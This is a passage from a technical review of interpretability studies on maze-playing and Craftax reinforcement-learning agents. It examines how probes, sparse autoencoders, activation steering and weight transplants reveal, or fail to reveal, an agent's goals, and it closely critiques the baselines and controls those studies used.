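The random network also scored above 0.5 for the cheese, although it had learned nothing. The researchers attribute this to the convolutional layout, which preserves the arrangement of the picture even with random weights, and to the residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output and so carry earlier information forward. The scores rose sharply at the points where these additions occur. Without the random network for comparison, someone could easily have mistaken those peaks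 for evidence of a learned representation.

The corner network is the stricter control because it had also learned to get through mazes. It presumably needed information about the walls and the mouse's position as much as the cheese network did, so general navigation skill doesn't explain why the cheese's position is easier to decode from the cheese network. The most likely explanation is that the cheese's position was useful when training the cheese network but redundant when training the corner network.

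However, the comparison doesn't show that the policy uses the position. These networks have a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward during training, and the cheese's position would help with that estimate even if the policy ignored it. The comparison is also between individual networks, and another training run of either kind might score differently. The researchers describe the experiments as initial exploration, and they withdrew their description of probe scores as a measure of mutual information after a reader raised the data processing inequality.

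They then used the scores as a simple goal detector. They recorded one step in each of 1,500 mazes, compared the scores for cheese and gem, and correctly predicted that the agent would go for the cheese. The detector also worked to some extent when a yellow star replaced the gem. But, as is usual with probes, it requires a list of candidate targets and can't distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

Probing also fails for the corner, because the researchers could decode the location of the top right from all of their networks. This makes sense because the corner is in the same place relative to every maze, and its position in the picture depends only on the maze's size, which is visible to any network. A policy can therefore head for the corner because of tendencies built into its weights, without computing anything that a probe would find only in corner-seeking networks. So for the 5-by-5 network,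 the probes can follow one of the two competing targets but can't reliably detect the other.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the 5-by-5 network, without training a probe or an autoencoder. The layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, 32,768 in all. According to Turner and colleagues, the search began when Grietzer looked through the channels that changed when the cheese was removed from the maze, and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When someone moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. The team eventually found eleven channels that visibly did this.

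Picking channels by eye shares some of a probe's weaknesses, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. Unlike a probe, it gives no accuracy score to compare with a baseline, and it can miss information spread thinly over many channels. Mini and colleagues therefore relied on interventions to test their choice.

They first resampled the eleven channels, replacing their activations with those from other mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, even if the walls differ, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other place. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese's location differed and in 11 per cent when it matched.

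The hypothesis doesn't require a change in every maze of the first kind, because the new position may lie in the same direction as the old one or be one the mouse would ignore anyway. The 11 per cent is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the figure would be near zero if the channels recorded only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also affect behaviour weakly in some other way.

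A second test measures the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes. It also includes a control that the first test lacks, repeating the procedure with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

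Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese's location changed, which supports the hypothesis. But they also had more effect than the random channels when the location stayed the same, and the hypothesis predicts almost no effect in that case. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than expected. They suggest the channels they picked may have an unusually strong influence on behaviour in general. They also note that an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. This second explanation seems fair, because the difference was much clearer at the decision squares.

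### Steering the mouse with one activation

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, a false value should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze, set the activation at the matching position in channel 55 to +5.5, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze, but the same size worked on others too.

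To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the edited policy favoured the direct path to each square. For a path of t steps, with action a_i in position s_i at each step, the measure is the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_t | s_t))^(1/t)

Taking the root makes paths of different lengths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, while editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value in each, gave 0.695. This difference compounds along a path. If every step had the average probability, the mouse would complete a direct path of ten steps about 1.3 per cent of the time in the first case and 2.6 per cent in the second.

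Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits for finding cheese, outside the eleven channels. If so, the earlier warning about redundant copies applies to ablating these channels alone. The gap could also arise because a hand-made edit only roughly reproduces the natural pattern of activations, and the test doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

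Steering also became less reliable the farther the target was from the path to the top right corner. In the discussion of the post, Turner's team roughly estimated that the edits succeed about half the time for targets in the top left and 14 per cent of the time for targets in the bottom right. At every distance from the path, though, the edited policy was more likely to reach the target than the unedited one.

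The evidence for an internal representation of the corner is weaker. Mini and colleagues altered mazes so that the mouse could reach a point farther up in the top right, and computed the difference in activations between the altered and original mazes. Adding this difference to the activations while the network ran made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. If the difference measured how strongly the corner attracts the mouse, subtracting it should have made the mouse less likely to go there, but it did not.

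### Direction channels near the output

Another researcher looked for where the choice between cheese and corner goes wrong. He compared the network's activations in two mazes that differed by one piece of wall, so that the route to the cheese began with a step up in one and a step to the right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed strongly between the two, and its summed activation was high when the route to the cheese led up. Channel 73 showed much the same pattern for routes that led right.

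When the cheese was in its training region and the sum was above 30, the cheese was almost always up the path, and the mouse went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95 per cent of 1,000 mazes with a high sum, but it usually didn't find the cheese. "The cheese is this way" had described channel 121 well only because, in the training region, the way to the cheese is nearly always also the way to the corner. The ambiguity in the toy example therefore also occurs in a trained network, where the researcher revealed it by moving the cheese.

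He then changed the values of channel 121 in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. The channel therefore contributes to the misgeneralisation, though it can't be the only cause. Several other channels in the layer push the mouse in particular directions, and he suggests that the network adds up these pushes and the mouse goes in the direction with the larger total. He did not control for the forks being closer to both destinations when the cheese is in its training region, which weakens the comparison.

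### "Cheese location" or "place to go"

Channel 55 and its neighbours could represent the position of the cheese, whether or not the mouse will go there, or the mouse's destination, whatever is there. The steering experiments don't distinguish these, because moving the positive patch should redirect the mouse in either case. In the discussion of the post, a reader similarly asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese, so a channel that supplies the position is part of it.

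That reply is reasonable as a definition, but the two labels predict different behaviour, and most of the evidence favours "cheese location". The mouse often ignores edits far from the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there. If the channels held the destination, later layers would only have to find a route to it, and an edit should work about equally well anywhere. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right. Later layers seem to receive a position and then determine whether the mouse goes there.

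A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues recorded the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted this "cheese vector" at every later step. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to choose the route to the cheese, and it often behaved as it would in a maze with no cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect, although a stronger signal of where to go should have drawn the mouse more strongly. The result would make sense if the vector instead reflects seeing the cheese, because an agent that already sees it gains nothing from seeing it more clearly.

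Mazes where the two labels lead to different predictions would settle the matter more directly. The mouse missed the cheese in about 1,500 of the 5,239 mazes with a fork, and in many of these it went to the corner. A researcher could read the eleven channels at the fork in those mazes. The channels should show a positive patch at the cheese if "cheese location" is the right label, or at the corner if "place to go" is. The researcher could also train one probe to predict the cheese's position and another to predict the square where the mouse ends up, then compare their scores on these mazes alone.

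An intervention could test the same thing by exchanging the eleven channels between two mazes with the cheese on the same square, one where the mouse goes to the cheese and one where it goes to the corner. The mouse should change its route if the channels encode a destination, but not if they encode the cheese's position. The 11 per cent result comes from a similar test and favours the cheese's position, but Mini and colleagues did not select the mazes by where the mouse went.

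How much such a test can reveal depends on the choice of mazes, and a change in layout may separate two goals only partly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives an example from a game in which the agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each one. An agent that also values keys for their own sake behaves almost normally in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but makes long detours for keys it can't use in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

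The better label may also depend on the layer. Halfway through the network, the channels track the cheese, even though the mouse may go elsewhere. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 predicts the mouse's next step better than it predicts the way to the cheese. The corner seems to gain its influence between these layers, so a probe for the cheese could succeed at the halfway layer without revealing that the mouse will ignore the cheese.

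### Which features of an object the agent pursues

Even "cheese location" may be too specific, because the cheese was the only object in the training mazes apart from the mouse. A network could find it by its colour, its shape or both. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A probe labelled "line" could have scored perfectly in training, although the agent was attracted mainly to the colour.

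*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this question on a much larger scale. Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects in small mazes. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which gave twelve possible targets. Some agents learned one target, and others learned a second after the first. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

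The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since an agent could have pursued its own target reliably and behaved erratically with everything else.

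Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the line and the gem, but the effect varied widely between features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Brown and Young also fitted a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of some features faster than others. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. On these figures, the result with the line and the gem is unsurprising, since a strong colour can easily outweigh a weak shape.

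Agents that learned a second target also still preferred features of the first, even when the two targets had none in common. When the targets did share a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new features. Researchers therefore can't rely only on an agent's most recent reward when choosing which labels to probe for.

Brown and Young measured only behaviour and did not look for the feature values inside the networks. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, using one type of network and one kind of maze. But their agents would be useful for probing because their preferences are already documented. A researcher could train separate probes for the positions of red objects and of crosses, and check whether each agent pursues the features that are most accessible in its network. A network trained on several targets may also encode them in different forms, as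 happened in an agent trained on four.

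## A maze agent with four targets: probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions on one network

The cheese network pursued one object, so it never had to distinguish between targets. In a master's project at the University of Cape Town, researchers applied probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions to the network of an agent that has to reach four targets in a fixed order. The probes decoded the current target almost perfectly in the middle layers, while the autoencoders produced no latent dedicated to a single target. The researchers conclude that the network uses the same channels for all four targets and distinguishes them by the level of activation. Their interventions show that the middle layers help determine where the agent goes, but the evidence about how the network encodes the targets is weaker than it appears from the scores.

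### The task and the network

The agent plays Heist, another Procgen game set in mazes. According to *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), the aim is to steal a gem hidden behind blue, green and red locks, each opened by a key of the same colour. The colours of the walls and background vary between mazes. A level can have up to three keys. The agent walks straight to the gem if there are no keys, but if there are three, it must first collect the blue, green and red keys in that order.

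The network has five convolutional layers (the cheese network has fifteen), followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. This reduced design comes from *Understanding RL Vision*, whose network had no memory and received one 64 by 64 picture at each step. The Heist network has the same kinds of layer, so its activations should depend only on the current picture.

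Training lasted about 800 million steps and used an unlimited supply of new levels, because the small network did not learn a successful policy from a fixed set. The trained network mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99. Most of the results come from one saved version of the network. Versions saved at other points in training showed the same general pattern, but the details of individual channels differed.

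Locks leave the agent no real choice of target, so the researchers also built mazes without them, where it could go directly to any of the four objects. It still took the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time, even though the gem was available. The agent had come to prefer the training order, and these mazes make it possible to study what determines that preference.

### Four objects in the same place

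The researchers began by comparing the network's activations when only the object at the end of the route differed. They placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and let it walk to the object once. At each step, they recorded the activations for four versions of the picture, identical except that the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem.

They then averaged each channel over all positions and plotted the average over time. In the channels that differed most between objects, the lines for the four objects rose and fell together but at different heights. The correlation between the lines averaged 0.956 in the layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. The researchers take this as evidence that the objects share channels and that the level of activation identifies the target.

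High correlations can't show this, because a dedicated channel would produce them too. Suppose that the average activation of channel c at step t, with object e in the maze, is

m_c(t, e) = s_c(t) + a_c(e)

Here s_c(t) depends on the walls and the agent's position, and a_c(e) is a constant shift for each object. The correlation over time between any two objects is exactly 1, whatever the shifts. A channel that responded only to the blue key might have a shift of 5 for that key and 0 for everything else, and its four lines would still be perfectly correlated. Only the spacing of the lines can distinguish a shared channel, which should have four different levels, from a dedicated one, which should have a single line apart from the rest. The researchers describe channels with separate levels for the different objects, which is better evidence for sharing than the correlations.

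Even four separate levels would not show that the channel encodes a target, because each picture contained only one object and the agent was always heading for it. A channel that merely responds to colour would also have a different level for each object. The researchers could test this by adding a second object that the agent walks past and changing that object's colour instead of the target's. If the levels shift just as much, the channel reflects what is visible in the maze.

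### What the probes could have decoded

The researchers trained linear probes to predict which object was the current target, and others to predict the direction in which to move. The layers appear here from left to right, in order from input to output:

| Probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
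| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

A score of 99.3 per cent looks like strong evidence that conv3a represents the agent's target. But in an ordinary level, the current target follows directly from which keys are left. Let b, g and r equal 1 if the blue, green or red key is still in the maze, and 0 if the agent has already collected it or the level never had one. A linear probe could then use these scores:

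blue = 4b, green = 2g, red = r, gem = 0.5

The highest score always belongs to the next object in the sequence. For example, if only the red key remains, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0.5. A network that detected the three keys without choosing between them could therefore give a linear probe perfect accuracy. We would expect the probe's high scores from conv2a onwards if the network had learned to recognise coloured keys.

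The researchers' published summary includes no raw-observation or random-network baseline, and the choice of baseline would matter a great deal. A linear probe on the pixels might do badly, because the keys move around, the locks have the same colours as the keys, and the background changes. The network would then seem to compute a target even if it only detected objects. A fairer baseline would give the probe b, g and r as inputs. It would be right in every ordinary level, so no result from the network could beat it, and conditional probing would find nothing left to explain. Ordinary levels therefore can't distinguish a network that represents its target from one that only detects the remaining keys, however accurate the probe is.

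In the mazes without locks, all the objects are visible and the agent does not always choose the same one. A researcher could train a probe on these mazes to predict which object the agent will go to, and the list of visible objects would no longer determine the answer. Always guessing blue would be right about 93 per cent of the time, so the researcher would need many mazes where the agent chooses another object, or new layouts that make its choice less predictable.

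The researchers also interpret the scores as showing two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers work out how to reach it. The scores fit a gradual change at least as well. Target scores do fall in the later layers, but the direction score was already 63.6 per cent in conv3a, fell to 51.7 per cent in conv4a, and peaked at only 67.3 per cent in fc2, where the target was still easier to decode than the direction.

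### Two scores that are too low

The probe on all of conv1a scored 20.0 per cent for the current target, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four equally common targets. Yet in the same layer the researchers found five single channels for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem, each with over 90 per cent accuracy. They suggest that the network first detects the objects in separate channels and combines the signals into a linearly decodable form only in conv2a.

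This explanation doesn't work if both kinds of probe had the same task. A linear probe on the whole layer can ignore any channel by giving it a weight of zero, so it can do everything that a linear probe on one channel can. It can also combine signals from separate channels, so their separation wouldn't hinder it.

The tasks may have differed slightly, with the single-channel probes answering yes-or-no questions such as "is the blue key the target?", but the low score would still be surprising. If the detectors for the blue key, the red key and the gem are each wrong in at most 10 per cent of frames, all three are right in at least 70 per cent of frames. A probe on the whole layer could name the correct target in all of those frames by using each detector's score for its own object and a constant zero for the green key. A result of 20 per cent would therefore mean that the probe's training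 had failed. Training may have stopped too early, or the probe may have fitted accidental details of its training data. The second is a particular risk in an early convolutional layer, where there are usually more positions and so more weights to fit.

The single-channel scores could also be misleadingly high. If the blue key is the target in a quarter of frames, a detector that always outputs "no" is right 75 per cent of the time. A detector that always outputs "yes" would score perfectly if "accuracy on blue keys" counts only frames that contain a blue key. The detectors may also have predicted whether an object was visible rather than whether it was the target. The researchers could check by giving both probes the same labels and frames, and by measuring the whole-layer probe's accuracy on its training data.

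The scores at fc3 raise a similar problem. The researchers attribute the drop to compression into the final action probabilities and the estimate of future reward. That could explain the loss of the target's identity, since the agent needs only a direction to move in, but it can't easily explain why a probe for direction scored 21.1 per cent. If fc3 determines the agent's next move, and the agent moves competently, then the direction has to be present there in some form, and it should be easy to decode from the action scores. Either this probe also failed to train properly, or its labels recorded something other than the agent's next move, or the layer serves mainly to estimate reward. Until it's clear which, the low scores at both ends of the network are weak evidence of where information appears and disappears.

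### Autoencoders without specialised latents

One channel can respond to several objects because the network has stored separate features in overlapping directions. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders to test for this in conv3a and conv4a. If each object had its own direction, they expected the autoencoder to give each one its own latent.

They trained five autoencoders per layer, each with four times as many latents as the layer has channels. Each autoencoder processed one position at a time, so a layer with 32 channels would have 128 latents at every position. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, the network achieved 99.6 per cent of its original performance at conv4a and 102 per cent at conv3a, where the extra 2 per cent is presumably chance. The autoencoders also explained nearly all the variance. But their latents behaved much like the original channels: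 their levels changed over the course of the game, and none was reserved for one object. The researchers conclude that the sharing is a real property of the network.

Near-perfect reconstruction doesn't support that conclusion, because an autoencoder can achieve it by copying the channels. For a channel with activation h_j, which may be negative, two latents are enough:

f⁺ = ReLU(h_j), f⁻ = ReLU(−h_j), h_j = f⁺ − f⁻

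Copying 32 channels in this way takes 64 latents, and these autoencoders would have 128. The latents would then show the same shared pattern as the channels even if the network had a separate direction for each object. A sparsity penalty discourages this copying, but a weak one might not prevent it, and a weak penalty could also explain such accurate reconstructions.

Counting the active latents would help settle this. If the autoencoder copied the channels, about 32 latents would be active at each position, one from each pair. If only two or three were active, it would have found a much more compact description. The published summary doesn't give this number. The researchers could also apply a random rotation to the activations before training the autoencoder, so that the original channels no longer line up with its inputs. If the latents still matched the original channels after the rotation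 was reversed, copying could not explain the match.

An autoencoder's width is also a poor guide to how many features it can separate. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) studied agents that estimate the value of each action. Sparse autoencoders trained on the most effective agents tended to have a consistent number of dead latents, which never fire. DuPlessie suggests that extra live latents may be unhelpful beyond a certain number. If so, the autoencoder may not use all of its latents, even though it has four times as many latents as channels, and using more may not give each key its own latent.

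Suppose the autoencoders worked well and the researchers are right that the network stores the four objects as levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 along one direction. The autoencoders still could not give each object its own latent. A standard latent is active whenever a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so along a single direction it can't be active at level 2 without also being active at level 1 or level 3. An autoencoder would instead use one latent for all four objects and vary its strength. The researchers' hypothesis therefore predicts that dedicated latents will be missing, but copying would also explain their absence.

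The result would be stronger evidence if the same procedure had found separate features where they were known to exist. For example, the researchers could add four artificial features to the recorded activations, each in its own direction and about as strong as the differences between objects, and train the autoencoders again. If the autoencoders recovered the four added features but still found no dedicated latents for the keys and the gem, separate directions for the real objects would be much less likely. Training five autoencoders on each layer does not replace this test, because all five could fail for the same reason.

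Expecting one latent per target may also be too strict. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on a policy that controls several robots. The paper uses measurements of the robots' behaviour to select a small set of latents for each behaviour to be changed, such as velocity or formation. A few latents might likewise identify the blue key together although none does so alone. A probe limited to a few latents would test this and show whether the target is spread over a handful of latents or nearly all of them.

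### Patching one location

The researchers judged whether a latent was specialised mainly by intervening on the network. They built a maze with each of the four objects at the end of a different arm, set one channel or latent to a chosen value at a single location, and recorded which object the agent pursued. Individual channels could redirect the agent to several objects, often at different values for different objects. The autoencoder's latents gave broadly the same result.

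This test could misclassify a perfectly specialised latent. Suppose a latent is normally active only where there is a blue key. Activating it at the green key's square could make later layers respond as if the blue key were there. An agent that prefers the blue key might then go to that square, and the test would record a redirection to the green key. Mini and colleagues similarly redirected the mouse to empty squares by editing a channel that follows the cheese, but this doesn't show that the channel represents empty squares. A more direct test would measure when each latent is active in unedited mazes and calculate its precision and recall for each object.

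Most of the successful edits also needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, a level that fewer than one activation in a thousand exceeds. Such an edit can produce an effect that never occurs in the working network. Imagine that a later unit computes

y = ReLU(0.1x − 2)

and that x almost never exceeds 10. The unit's output is then zero in practically every frame, so the agent's behaviour does not depend on x through this unit. If a researcher sets x to 50, the output jumps to 3 and may send the agent somewhere else. The edit has revealed a connection in the weights, but it gives no reason to think that the agent uses this connection to choose a target.

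The researchers acknowledge this and say that these edits explore the geometry of the representation and do not reproduce the network's normal behaviour. That seems right, and it also limits the comparison between channels and latents, which can have similar effects at extreme values but different effects at normal ones. Repeating the test with values that the channel takes in other mazes would show how much of the effect remains.

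### Shifting a whole layer

The researchers also added the same number to every activation in a layer. They reasoned that if the level of activation identifies the target, shifting all the levels should change the target. They tested a range of numbers in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm.

| Layer | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of trials |
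| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12.2% |

The agent could still navigate the maze, although at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. The highest rate for the gem was 50 per cent, with an offset at conv1a. No offset at conv4a raised it above about 3 per cent.

The offset changed the result from 93 per cent blue to 94 per cent green, and the researchers found that other kinds of steering gave much less precise control. Average activations are strongly negative at the start of the game, when there is much left to collect, and rise each time the agent collects something. The researchers propose that adding a positive offset makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next.

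On this account, increasing the positive offset should make the agent target the red key and then the gem. At conv4a, however, the red key became the usual target only with a negative offset, which should have imitated an even earlier stage. The researchers are unsure why, but mention that it may be some kind of wraparound. They also say it is hard to predict which offset will produce which target. The account therefore explains the change from blue to green but not the rest of the pattern, and the researchers had to search for offsets that produced the remaining targets.

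The layout of the maze may offer a simpler explanation. The researchers varied where each object lay within its arm. If each object also stayed in the same arm throughout, an offset that made the agent prefer one direction would look the same as one that made it prefer one key. A uniform offset could plausibly have that effect, because it adds no information about where anything is. If the next layer computes Wh + b directly from the shifted activations, then

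W(h + δ·1) + b = Wh + b + δ·W1

where 1 is a vector of ones and δ is the offset. The extra term δ·W1 is the same in every maze, so in that case the edit only changes the constants of the next layer. If the activations first pass through a ReLU, the effect does vary with the picture, but the offset itself still contains nothing about keys. Moving the objects between arms would separate the two explanations. An offset that truly selects the green key should lead the agent to it in whichever arm it lies.

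Random edits of the same size would be another useful control. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) used this control with a robot that had to approach either red or yellow chips. The experimenters added either vectors associated with one of the colours or random vectors of the same strength to the robot's policy network, with ten runs per condition. The results for the two kinds of vector overlapped, and naming the colour in the robot's instructions had a clearer effect. Without the random vectors, some of the variation in the results could have been mistaken for successful steering.

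Choosing the best offset after trying many also exaggerates its effect. The grid-world experiments in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) used only validation data to choose the strength of each edit, and included a random-activation baseline. The shift to 94 per cent green is too large for selection alone to explain, but selection could matter much more for the 12.2 per cent gem result, which appeared at one particular offset.

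### Setting regions of the maze to zero

The most convincing intervention used a value within the normal range. The researchers noticed that negative activations followed the layout of the maze and covered areas the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose sharply towards zero. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of one episode to −0.8 near the end.

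The researchers therefore set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze and left the fourth unchanged. The walls did not move and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the unchanged arm in every trial. In the example they show, it went to the green key instead of the blue one. When they moved the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. They then removed channels from the edit one by one. Editing 13 of the 32 was enough to keep the success rate at 100 per cent, but leaving out one more could lower it by up to 25 per cent.

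This is good evidence that the agent's route depends on what these channels contain about each part of the maze. It also helps to choose between the researchers' two descriptions of the negative values, that they mark places the agent still has to visit and that they suppress future targets until their turn comes. If negative values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should have made that arm more attractive. The agent avoided the arm instead, which favours the idea that they mark places worth visiting.

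But the researchers overstate this result by treating it as the stronger causal evidence that the level of activation identifies the target. The effect was the same whichever object was in the arm, so it doesn't depend on the network telling the objects apart. Erasing the activations for three arms may have hidden everything in them, including the objects and the paths to them. An agent would then go to the remaining arm even if the network represented the colours of the keys in some other way.

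Zero is a normal value for one activation, but setting 13 or more channels to zero across a whole region may create a combination that no real maze would produce. The rise towards zero after each collection suggests that something similar happens in normal play, at least in some channels. Copying in the activations from the same maze with that arm empty would avoid the problem. To test whether the activations identify the key, the researchers could replace those around a blue key with those from around a green one, leaving the rest of the maze as it was. If they do identify it, the agent should treat the blue key as green.

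### Where the results fall among the eight outcomes

If the probe scores count as a success, the Heist results belong in the row of the earlier table where the probe and the intervention succeed and the autoencoder fails. The autoencoder is unlikely to have missed a weak variable, which is one explanation in that row, because the network performed almost as well with the reconstructions as with the original activations. The target's identity is more likely to be spread over several latents, or to depend on how strongly a shared latent fires. If so, a probe trained on the reconstructions should do about as well as one trained on the original activations. Restricting the probe to a few latents would help distinguish the two possibilities.

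Without a baseline, though, the probe hasn't met the table's condition for success. If a list of the remaining keys predicts the target just as well as the probe does, only the intervention succeeds. One explanation the table gives for that outcome is that a broad edit disturbs the agent in a way that happens to fit the hypothesis. This is plausible for an offset applied to an entire layer, but less so for the edits to single arms, because the researchers could predict their effect in advance.

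The researchers contrast the shared channels in Heist with the dedicated cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found, and suggest that networks with one goal may represent goals differently from networks with several. The two networks also differ in depth, game and how their designers chose the training levels, so the number of goals may not explain the difference. The eleven cheese channels also may not be specific to cheese. Cheese was the only target in those mazes, so a channel that responded to any target would have looked like a cheese channel. In Heist, such a channel would have responded to all three keys and the gem.

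## Craftax, ant-maze and grid-world agents: how far probe accuracy depends on the comparison

In Heist, a list of the remaining keys was enough to identify the agent's target, so the probe's high accuracy revealed little about the network. The same problem arises in three other studies of agents. In the game Craftax, probes on the raw observation were about as accurate as probes on the network. In a simulated maze, one kind of probe scored almost perfectly on very different representations of the goal, including a random one. In a study of a language model on small grids, a rule that ignores the model would probably have labelled cells in the smallest grids more accurately than the probes did.

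### Craftax: accurate probes and an equally accurate baseline

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, crafts tools, fights monsters and earns a reward for each new achievement. Many achievements depend on others, so a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Bush (2025) chose the game for *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* because these dependencies might encourage an agent to track a current goal. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and a memory of past observations. It received the game state as symbols and trained for a billion steps.

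Bush trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were linear probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concludes that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation, and that the agent therefore does not appear to represent explicit goals.

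The second claim does not follow from the first. By the data processing inequality, an agent's activations cannot contain more information about such a label than its observation history does, whether or not the agent has an explicit goal. A probe can show that the network has made the information more accessible, but in Craftax the baseline was already so accurate that there was little improvement left to detect.

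Suppose an agent stores a variable G, which is "gather wood" when the inventory holds no wood and "mine stone" otherwise, and its later layers choose every action based on G. This agent represents an explicit goal by any reasonable standard. But a linear probe on the observation can predict G perfectly from one inventory entry, so a probe on the activations cannot do better. An agent that reacts directly to the inventory without storing G would produce the same two scores. The comparison therefore cannot detect a goal of this kind, so equal accuracy does not show that the agent lacks one.

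The result does count against another kind of goal, one held in memory. The agent has memory, so it could have chosen a target and kept pursuing it after the target could no longer be inferred from the current observation. If it often did this and stored the target in a linear form, probes on its activations should have beaten a baseline given only the current observation. A researcher could look for such targets by comparing the two only when the baseline's prediction is uncertain, for instance when the agent needs both wood and coal and they are equally close.

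The failed steering is harder to interpret. A probe for "gather wood" may have learned mainly to detect a nearby tree. Adding its vector would then at most make the network respond as if a tree were there, which would not change the agent's goal. The edits may also have been too weak, or other layers may have contained a second copy of the information.

### Transplanting weights between agents

Bush had more success with the network's weights. *Trying to isolate objectives* had earlier proposed training a network on one reward until it has learned its environment well, then training it on an unrelated reward to see which weights change. The idea is that the second round should mostly change the weights that represent the objective.

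*Searching for Goals*, another version of Bush's write-up, sets out the procedure in three steps. Bush first trained the finished agent for another 50 million steps on a new reward, with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights. There were twelve such rewards, including ones for killing cows, making torches, mining coal and placing stone on water. Bush then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent:

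θ_i = θ_i(tuned) if |θ_i(tuned) − θ_i(base)| is among the largest k per cent, and θ_i(base) otherwise

Finally, Bush measured how much of the new reward the altered agent earned over 1,000 episodes. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to match the fully retrained agent. When Bush transplanted the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

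This is a real change in behaviour, which the probe vectors never produced. But the transplanted weights come from training on the new reward, so their success shows how small a change can redirect the agent, not that the original agent already stored its goals in those places. The penalty also pushed the retraining towards small changes. The original agent could already do most of the rewarded tasks, because ordinary Craftax rewards each of them the first time it is done. To earn the cow reward, the agent may only have needed to keep killing cows after the first.

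Bush cites the overlap between separate retraining runs as evidence that the weights correspond to particular goals. Five runs on the same reward shared many of their most-changed weights, whereas five random selections of weights would share almost none. Random selection is a weak comparison because all five runs started from the same network, and some of its weights may change a lot under any reward. Overlap between runs on different rewards is a better comparison, and Bush found notable overlap there too, particularly between hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. Only overlap between same-reward runs that exceeds this level would be evidence of goal-specific weights, and measuring the difference requires the same number of runs in both comparisons.

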